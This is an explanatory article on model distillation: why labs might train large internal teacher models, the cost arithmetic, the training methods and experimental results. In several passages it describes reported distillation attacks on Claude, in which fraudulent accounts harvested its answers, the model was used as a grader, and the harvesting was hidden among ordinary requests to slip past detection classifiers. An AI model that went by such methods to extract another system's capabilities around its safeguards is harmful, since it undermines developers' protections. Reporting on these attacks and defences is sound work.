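# Large AI models kept inside labs to train the smaller models they sell

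## Teachers, students and the cost of running a model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and charge for their use. Each sells a big, expensive model and cheaper ones, which often get part of their ability from a bigger model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading labs "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions for their customers". The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same practice.

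The large model that teaches a smaller one may itself be on sale, or it may be one that no customer has ever used, because the lab kept it for its own work or found it too expensive to run for the public. It is hard for outsiders to tell how common the second case is, because developers publish little about how they make their commercial models. Most of the evidence is indirect, and understanding it requires some technical terms.

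### Tokens, parameters and training

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes contains about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

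The calculation uses the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many of the largest models with published designs use only some of their parameters for each token. These models, called mixtures of experts, contain many separate blocks of parameters (the experts), and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4 percent, are active for any one token.

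A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs to run (at 16 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 5.6 terabytes), and its active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token takes. Someone who knows only that a model has a trillion parameters therefore knows rather little about what it costs to run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives both counts for a large and a small model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Pro version has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and the Flash version has 284 billion and 13 billion. Flash needs less than a fifth of the memory and about a quarter of the arithmetic per token.

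Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Moonshot AI pretrained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers first show it examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers.

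Published recipes have more steps than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small, fully open model whose training went from pretraining through "mid-training", an extension to longer texts and two kinds of tuning on example answers, and ended with reinforcement learning under several teacher models. Another model can help at almost any of these stages, by writing pretraining text or example answers, or by doing the scoring. Training text written by a model is usually called synthetic data.

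### What running a model costs

Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called serving, or inference. A lab pays for a training run once, but it pays for serving with every token that users read or write. Developers whose programs send requests to the models through an API (application programming interface) pay per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The rates below come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of November 2026.

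| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |

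Anthropic gives the example of an hour's coding with Opus 5.5 that takes in 50,000 tokens and produces 15,000, at a cost of 50 cents. The same tokens would cost a dollar at Fable 5.2's rates and a little over one cent at Haiku 5.5's. A business running a million such sessions a day would pay $1 million a day with Fable 5.2 or $12,500 with Haiku 5.5, which helps explain why labs put so much work into their small models.

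These are prices, though, and the labs keep most of their serving costs secret. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to model size. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, the previous version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. It still lists Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from a lower tier, for more, at $15 and $75.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The soup was too hot", and the student has processed the first four words. From the text alone, it can learn only that the next word was "hot". A teacher given the same four words assigns a probability to every possible next word. The table compares the teacher's probabilities for three words with those of two imaginary students.

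| Next word | The text alone | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| salty | 0% | 39% | 39% | 1% |
| purple | 0% | 1% | 1% | 39% |

The usual measure of a student's error is cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ is the target probability of word *i* and qᵢ is the student's. Measured against the text alone, both students have an error of 0.51, because only "hot" counts and both give it 60 percent. Measured against the teacher, student A has an error of 0.72, the lowest possible here, and student B has an error of 2.11. Training on the teacher's probabilities will therefore lower the probability student B gives to "purple" straight away, whereas training on the text would require enough other sentences about soup.

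Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, and they called the teacher's probabilities "soft targets" and the single correct answer a "hard" one. They also dealt with an obvious snag. A good teacher is often nearly certain, and then the runners-up get probabilities so tiny that they hardly affect the error. The remedy was to divide the raw scores zᵢ, from which the model computes its probabilities, by a number T, the temperature:

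qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. At T = 2, the probability of "purple" rises from 1 percent to almost 7 percent, and the probability of "salty" moves closer to that of "hot". Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student uses T = 1 afterwards.

A student trained on a teacher's written answers gets only the words in those answers, not the probabilities the teacher assigned to other words. A teacher used as a reward model scores the student's own answers instead of providing answers to copy, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

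"Distillation" now covers training on a teacher's written answers as well as on its probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can only train on written answers, because the APIs do not expose the information needed to train on probabilities. A lab that owns both models can do either. It can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. The final stage of the Instella recipe uses this method.

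A single teacher can fill several of these roles. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from Claude. It said one of them, DeepSeek, had collected written-out reasoning as training text and had also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics.

### Where the method came from

In a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean recalled that Google had a collection of 300 million images and that its researchers got much better results from specialist models. One model would be very good at mammals, another at indoor scenes, and so on, with up to perhaps 50 working together as an ensemble. Serving 50 models to label a picture was impractical, so the idea was to compress them into one that Google could afford to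 run. Oriol Vinyals gives the same motive in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, where he calls running all the models in parallel "incredibly cumbersome and expensive".

The 2015 paper gives the same motive as Dean, but its details differ from his memory, and it is the more reliable source for what the team had achieved by then. Hinton and colleagues describe 100 million images and 61 specialists, and say they had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists back into a single network. They did compress a set of ten speech-recognition models of the type behind voice search on Android phones. One such model classified 58.9 percent of short slices of sound correctly. The ten together reached 61.1 percent, and a single model trained on their pooled predictions reached 60.8 percent. The team credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already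 compressed an ensemble into one model in 2006.

Another of their experiments is closer to present practice because the teacher was one large network rather than a group. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The remaining difference between teacher and student, here seven errors, is the teacher-student gap. The student gained much of the benefit of the large network's training on slightly shifted copies of the images, although its own training didn't include them.

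Dean told Latent Space that today's practice is "not that different". Google now often distils a single much larger model, instead of the 50 specialists, into a much smaller one.

### Four separate claims

Dean's interviewers then asked whether Google was keeping Ultra, the largest size in its original Gemini range, in-house and distilling from it. He replied that Google has many kinds of models, that some are internal ones "not necessarily meant to be released or served", and that it can distil from Pro "as well" into the cheaper Flash. The "as well" suggests that Google also distils from some of its internal models, but Dean didn't name any it had used this way or give any sizes.

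People who discuss hidden teacher models tend to make four claims at once: that a larger model exists, that it taught the public one, that the lab built it mainly for that purpose, and that the lab withheld it because of what it costs to run. Each claim needs its own evidence. Lambert makes most of them when he writes in Interconnects that frontier labs have "internal-only models for generating synthetic data". He may well be right, but he gives no source.

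The existence of a larger model is usually the easiest of the four to establish, because a developer can simply say so. But an internal model may be more capable than the public one without having more parameters, because it is newer or has had more reinforcement learning.

The quality of a small public model does not show whether a particular larger model taught it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists several ways to make a small, efficient model without a teacher, including better training data, a narrower task, fewer bits per parameter and removing parameters that matter little. Anthropic's statement that labs "routinely" distil their own models is good evidence of the practice in general, but it does not identify the teacher of any given product or imply that the teacher is hidden. The Frontier Model Forum refers to smaller versions of "flagship models", which companies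 normally sell.

A lab's purpose is harder to establish, because it depends on what the lab intended when it began. A lab may train a model to sell, find it too weak or too expensive, and use it as a teacher rather than waste it. The finished student would look the same as if the lab had planned this from the start. Only plans from before the training run, or an account from someone who knew them, could show which had happened. This is one reason people still argue about Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced but never released.

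Cost is only one reason a lab might hold a model back. It may still be testing the model, in which case the delay is only release lag, the time between a model's first use inside the lab and its general availability. It may also be worried about misuse. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone at twice the price of Opus 5.5, and it attributes the model's limits on biology and cybersecurity to the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons, without mentioning expense. Security teams that want the advanced cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 have to apply to Anthropic. Labs also sometimes sell models that are expensive to serve, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 for a time in 2025. The claim that a lab held a model back because of cost therefore needs some evidence that the lab considered the cost of serving it and decided against release for that reason.

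## Why a lab might train a model it does not sell

The usual explanation for training a large model only to teach smaller ones is that a small model costs so much less to run that the savings soon cover the cost of making it. A short formula shows when this is true.

### Lifetime compute

Engineers count a model's work in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each active parameter. Training takes about six, because after each prediction the training program works backwards through the model to find how every parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the prediction did. A model with N active parameters that trains on D tokens and serves T tokens over its working life therefore needs roughly

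6ND + 2NT

operations. T includes both the tokens that users send and the tokens that the model writes.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind had asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute, without counting the cost of serving it. Their answer, known by the name of their model Chinchilla, was to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of serving and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given quality. They took over the Chinchilla formula for a model's prediction error:

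L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average cross-entropy on new text, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that the DeepMind team fitted to about 400 training runs. Parameters and training text have separate terms, so a developer can use fewer parameters, train on more text, and reach the same L. The smaller model then costs more to train and less to run.

Sardana and colleagues calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters can match one with 13 billion if it is trained for longer. Serving 2 trillion tokens takes 5.2 × 10²² operations with the larger model and 2.8 × 10²² with the smaller. The longer training adds 0.7 × 10²² operations, so the developer saves 1.7 × 10²², or 17 percent of the total. Heavier use favours a bigger cut in size. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, the better choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text,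 which saves 28 percent. Meta used much more text relative to model size for its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

When Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the error kept falling, but more slowly than the formula predicts when it is fitted only to runs of ordinary length. A lab that relies on extra text alone will therefore need more of it for each improvement than it expected. Distillation is another way to improve a small model, but it requires a large one.

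### When a student pays for itself

Suppose a lab has trained a teacher with 600 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It can sell the teacher, or it can train a student with 100 billion active parameters on the same text and sell that instead. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher has to process all 15 trillion tokens again to produce them.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
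|---|---|---|
| Teacher scores the student's training text | 2 × 600 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Student trains on it | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Total cost of making the student | | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Saving on each token served | 2 × (600 billion − 100 billion) | 10¹² |

Dividing the cost by the saving gives 27 trillion tokens. If customers use more than that, the lab does better to make the student.

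27 trillion tokens is not many for a popular product. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services. At that rate, 27 trillion tokens would take six and a quarter hours. The paper also reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. A specialist model that serves only 1 trillion tokens in its lifetime would not recover the cost of a student.

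The table leaves out the 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher because the lab needs them whichever model it sells. But a lab that builds a teacher only to train a student could instead use the same compute to train the student directly. The teacher's training and scoring together take 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the student on another 120 trillion tokens. Building the teacher makes sense only if learning from it improves the student more than those extra tokens would, and the lab has to run experiments to find out.

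The teacher's part can also take much less compute than in the table. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, into smaller models that are already pretrained. The 600-billion-parameter teacher could generate that many tokens with about 5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the number used in the student's own training. The break-even point would then drop from 27 trillion served tokens to about 9 trillion.

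All these figures depend on the student being as good as the teacher, which is the most doubtful assumption in the calculation. If the student needs twice as many tokens to finish the same job, because it reasons for longer or has to try again, it still uses only a third of the teacher's arithmetic, but the lab breaks even only after work that would have taken the teacher about 34 trillion tokens. If the student needs six times as many tokens, the lab saves nothing. Some jobs will be beyond the student however many tokens it uses, and a count of operations leaves out the extra income from customers who need the teacher for those jobs.

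The lab also has to guess T before training starts. Sardana and colleagues point out that a developer fixes a model's size at that stage, without yet knowing how many people will use it.

### Fitting a large model on the chips

The formula assumes that every operation takes the same amount of chip time, but in practice the time varies widely. According to Sardana and colleagues, training usually uses 40 to 60 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Writing text can use as little as 1 percent, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips have to read the parameters from memory for each one, which can take far longer than the arithmetic. If training uses 50 percent of capacity and writing uses 1 percent, an operation takes fifty times as much chip time in writing as in training. The student in the example would then make up for the chip time used in training after writing about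 half a trillion tokens.

One percent is a bad case, and a busy service can do much better by answering many people at once. Epoch AI calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI with a trillion total parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in a little under a thousandth of a second at the chips' full speed. One reading is enough to write the next token for every user on the rack, so more users can share the same reading time. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, reading is the bottleneck up to about 870 users, and arithmetic is the bottleneck beyond that. By Epoch AI's equations, the same rack with a tenth as many users produces about a seventh of the output.

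This makes large models awkward to sell. A high price keeps customers few, and having few customers makes each token expensive to produce.

The rack also has to hold the whole model, including the parameters that a given token doesn't use. It needs memory for the intermediate results of each conversation too, which the chips keep to avoid reprocessing the entire text for every new token. The table shows how large a model each system could hold if the lab stored parameters at 8 bits and used half the memory for them. The chips in each system are linked closely enough to work as a single machine.

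| Nvidia system | Chips | Memory (terabytes) | Largest model (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | 0.3 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 | 6.7 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20.7 | 10.4 trillion |

At 4 bits per parameter, the limits double. A lab can exceed them by splitting a model across several machines, but each token then has to pass through each machine in turn over slower connections. A model that fits on one GB200 rack would need about 21 of the H100 servers that were standard in 2023. Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. A lab that withheld a model of several trillion parameters in 2024 because it was too slow and expensive to serve might reasonably have sold the same model in 2026.

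Even the older limit was commercial rather than physical. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that the hardware of the time could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. That is 75 times the $40 that Anthropic now charges for the same amount of output from Fable 5.2. Erdil's reasons why the models on sale had apparently shrunk since GPT-4 included distillation and the surge in demand after GPT-4's release. He expected the shrinking to stop as hardware improved, because a bigger model should make better use of a large enough budget for each answer.

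Long reasoning, by contrast, favoured small models because it makes speed matter more. Erdil gives the example of a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token it shows the user, so a 1,000-token answer takes 11,000 tokens. At 15 tokens a second the user waits twelve minutes, and at 100 a second less than two. Long prompts also require more memory and reading time for each conversation. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second in answer to 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, which are common when a model works as an agent on a large codebase, the estimate drops to 500 million.

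Hardly any of this matters when a model is used to train another. When a teacher model scores a finished text, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so the chips work about as efficiently as in training. If it has to generate example answers, the lab can run thousands at once and wait overnight for the results. A model that would make a poor product can therefore still be a good teacher, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect that labs keep some large models internal.

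### Chips that could serve someone else

Even a large model that covers its running costs may be a bad use of chips. A lab has a limited number of them, and more can take months or years to arrive. In the worked example, the teacher needs six times as much computation per token as the student. Unless customers will pay about six times as much for the teacher's tokens, the lab earns more by using the chips to run the student.

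Chips were scarce in 2026, though it is hard to say how scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. It calls its measures of demand imperfect, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. It estimates that the newest Nvidia chips could still have handled all the world's traffic at the end of 2025 if prompts were short or medium-length, and that the shortage is in long agent tasks. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

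OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that a shortage of chips kept better models off the market. At a dinner in San Francisco in August 2025, a week after the company launched GPT-5, he said that OpenAI had better models and "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, ten reporters attended and the dinner was on the record. In The Verge's account, which OODA Loop reproduces, Altman also said that traffic from developers had doubled in 48 hours and that "We're out of GPUs", meaning the chips that run the models.

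Altman was in a position to know, and his remark is good evidence that better models existed and that capacity was at least part of the reason customers couldn't have them. He didn't say that they were larger than GPT-5, and they could have been the same size but used up capacity by reasoning for longer. He also didn't say that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on their outputs. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since he told the same reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. In Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he also says that without the data centres "we just keep disappointing our customers".

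Anthropic's position on Claude Mythos is less clear. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 of the company's internal documents, including drafts of a blog post about the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in the drafts Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The drafts also included a plan to release Mythos slowly because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and described the documents as early drafts.

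In public, Anthropic then gave only the second reason, saying that it had imposed the restriction solely for safety. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports this statement, along with some sceptics' suspicion that the company couldn't handle the extra demand. One sceptic, Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he shared the worry about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos at scale. Whaling was guessing from outside, so Anthropic's own drafts, written before the argument began, are better evidence. They suggest that both reasons counted.

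Capacity was still a problem when Anthropic put Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on sale in June 2026. Developers who paid by the token got full access on the first day. Subscribers on flat-rate plans got it only until June 22, after which they would have to buy credits, and Anthropic said it would extend the period "if capacity allows". The difference shows that scarce chips alone don't force a lab to withhold a model, because the lab can set a per-token price high enough to keep demand within what its chips can handle. Withholding makes sense when that price would be so high that hardly anyone would pay it, or when the lab would rather use the chips for something else.

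### Protection from rivals

Competitors can learn from a model once it is on sale. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges with it, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, a lab that releases a better model can expect rivals to start copying it within a day.

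It is uncertain how much a company gains by training on a stronger lab's outputs. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and concludes that the company may need several times less compute to reach a given level of ability, but doubts that this would close a tenfold gap in compute. A company could plausibly collect enough text, since MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1.

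A lab that sells only the student limits the damage from copying, because rivals can copy the student but never see the teacher's answers. Epoch AI mentions that leading labs could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for others to keep up. Epoch AI is describing a possibility, which is not evidence that any lab has withheld a model for this reason.

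Anthropic chose a compromise with Fable 5, using classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests) to look for signs of distillation, the harvesting of a model's answers to train another model. When the classifiers flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry work the same way, and Anthropic says fewer than 5 percent of sessions trigger any of them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* also lists distillation among the requests that go to Opus 4.8.

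Anthropic says the safeguard is for safety, because copying could spread abilities close to Fable 5's to models that lack its protections. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic also deliberately weakened the help Fable 5 gave at launch with building highly capable AI, such as designing pretraining systems, and didn't tell users. It has since changed this.

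Such filters can't catch everything. Anthropic says one of the networks that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the harvesting among ordinary customers' requests. Keeping a model off sale is safer. But Anthropic described the harvesting in detail in February and sold its best model to the public less than four months later, so the fear of copying evidently didn't outweigh the reasons to sell.

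### Reasons to sell anyway

The most obvious of those reasons is revenue. At the August 2025 dinner, Altman said "We're profitable on inference" and added that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training (quoted in Willison, 2025). A company in that position wants to earn back the cost of each expensive training run, and a model used only to train other models earns money indirectly, through sales of those models.

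Competition limits how long a lab can wait. Customers who can't get the best model from one company may go to another, a danger Lee describes for Anthropic. A withheld model also loses value as rivals catch up. A lab that is well ahead can keep its best model back for a few months, but if a competitor is about to release something as good, the lab gives up sales and gains little by waiting.

A lab can impress people with a model they can't buy, so reputation is a weaker reason to sell one than it may seem. Fortune suggested that announcing Mythos could improve Anthropic's standing with business customers, even though almost none of them could use it at the time.

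Selling a model may also give its developer useful data, because customers' requests show what people want and where the model fails. Some companies train on these requests. For Mythos-class models, though, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of business customers' traffic and promises not to train new models on it, so it gets little training text from those sales.

A lab can sell a large model at a high price to the customers who need it most and also use it to train a cheaper one for everyone else. Withholding the large model entirely makes most sense when it is only slightly better than the smaller one. Few customers would then pay several times the price for it, and the lab would earn more by using its chips to serve the smaller model.

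## What experiments show a student can learn from a larger teacher

A small model saves its developer money only if it can do most of the large model's work. Labs rarely publish direct comparisons between a product and its teacher, so the best evidence comes from experiments with open models, in which most students have fewer than 10 billion parameters. They show fairly well which kinds of ability pass from teacher to student, but the gaps between student and teacher could be wider or narrower for the much larger models that labs sell.

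### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The most direct method compares the teacher's and student's probabilities at every position in a training text. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token *i*, both softened by the temperature (here written τ), the student's loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L_KD = −τ² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections to the student by a factor of about τ², and the τ² in front restores them. A lab can also mix this loss with the ordinary one:

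L = (1 − λ) L_text + λ L_KD

With λ = 0 the student learns only from the text, and with λ = 1 only from the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, used λ = 1 and found that a temperature of τ = 1 gave the best students. The temperature may therefore matter less for language models than it did for the digit recognisers of 2015.

This method works only if the teacher and student split text into the same tokens. The lab also has to run the teacher on all of the student's training text.

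### Learning from written answers

A lab can avoid both requirements by having the teacher write answers and training the student on them as if they were ordinary text. Over many answers, the token frequencies approach the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher finished the soup sentence a hundred times, about 39 of the endings would be "salty".

A student model needs many answers from its teacher. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports training an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on 400,000 questions with answers written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The student model then solved 60 percent of the problems in AIME'24, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Its score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and the company estimates that reaching 70 percent would take about 2 million questions.

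Training on the teacher's written answers also leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. The teacher seldom makes a weaker model's errors, so its answers seldom show how to recover from them. One early mistake can then take the student further and further from anything it saw in training. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach.

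Some labs have the teacher or the student write several answers to each question, use another model to score them, and train the student only on the best. This removes many errors, but each answer gets a single score, which doesn't show which steps were good or bad. Filtering also can't supply a good answer when every attempt fails, so those questions drop out and the training set leans towards easier ones.

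### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher reads the student's own answer in one pass and computes how probable it would have found each token. Training then makes tokens that the teacher found unlikely less probable. The quantity to reduce is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = E[ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

In this formula, x is a token the student wrote, q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities the student and teacher gave it after the same preceding text, and E is the average over the student's writing. The formula measures how much higher the student's probabilities for its own tokens are than the teacher's, on average. If student B from the soup example writes "purple", to which it gives 39 percent and the teacher 1 percent, the penalty is ln 0.39 − ln 0.01, or 3.66. If it writes "hot", to which both give the same probability,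 the penalty is zero.

Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. A student model with 4 billion parameters solved it as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the words that began each error in its reasoning. The final answer, though wrong, got almost no penalty because it followed from the reasoning before it.

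The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's tokens. The forward version averages over the teacher's, as the loss for matching probabilities does. If a student gives "hot" 99 percent and "salty" and "purple" half a percent each, its forward KL is 1.41 but its reverse KL is only 0.47. The student almost never writes "salty", so on-policy distillation almost never corrects it for giving that word too little probability.

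The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the method with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on teacher-written answers. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
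| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours, though training the teacher would take far more than the 1,800 hours distillation used. The report also gives the share of AIME'24 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. This share stayed at 90.0 percent after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3 percent after distillation. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem, which is weak evidence that the teacher gave the student new abilities.

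Thinking Machines tried to replicate the result and raised its own student's score on AIME'24 from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 training steps. It estimates that this took a ninth of the compute needed to train on more teacher-written answers if those answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Both figures depend on the estimate of 2 million questions, and nobody ran training at that scale. The company had planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher but switched to the finished Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better. Teacher and student were therefore the same size, so although the replication is good evidence that the method needs little compute, it doesn't show whether a student can learn from a larger model.

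### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues asked when a lab should distil a model during pretraining and when it should train the model on more text instead. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, at several fixed levels of student compute. In another, they kept four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training. They also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes.

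The teacher's size turned out to matter only through how well it predicted text. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produced equally good students if their own errors were equal. The team summarised the runs in a formula that predicts the student's error to within about 1 percent:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

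L_S and L_T are the errors of the student and teacher, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. L̃_S is the error the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The student's error is the teacher's error plus a shortfall in imitating the teacher. The last bracket is close to the Chinchilla formula and makes the shortfall smaller when the student is larger or trains on more tokens. The factors before that bracket make the shortfall larger as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

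As in the worked example of the 600-billion-parameter teacher, a lab spends compute on training the student, having the teacher score the student's text, and training the teacher. The lab's best choice depends on which of these it still has to do.

| Teacher | Extra compute to count | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained | Scoring the student's text | Distillation, unless the student's budget is very large |
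| Not yet trained, but with several students or other uses | Scoring and a share of the teacher's training | Possibly distillation |
| Not yet trained, and for one student only | Scoring and all of the teacher's training | Ordinary training |

Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, ordinary training works as well as learning from a teacher if the student gets enough text and compute. Larger students need more of both to reach that point.

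In the worked example, the lab could instead use the teacher's share of the compute to train the student on another 120 trillion tokens. If the result from these much smaller models holds at that scale, a lab with only one student in mind should do that rather than secretly train a giant teacher. But labs usually sell models in several sizes and replace them every few months. A single teacher could serve all of them, and the lab's own staff could use it too, so the experiments aren't evidence against training a shared teacher.

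The experiments also suggest that a lab paying for everything wouldn't choose a very large teacher. When all costs were counted, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because a larger one costs too much to run over all the student's training text. A very large teacher makes more sense when the lab already has one for another reason, or when the student needs only a few billion tokens from it.

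A lab may not have another 120 trillion tokens of good text, and the study found that distillation did better than ordinary training when text was limited and the teacher was free. The study also measured only how well models predict web text and left out reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 figures suggest that a lab could put the most expensive reinforcement learning into one teacher and pass the results on to each student at a much lower cost. That is probably a better reason to build a shared teacher than any benefit in pretraining.

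### When a better teacher makes a worse student

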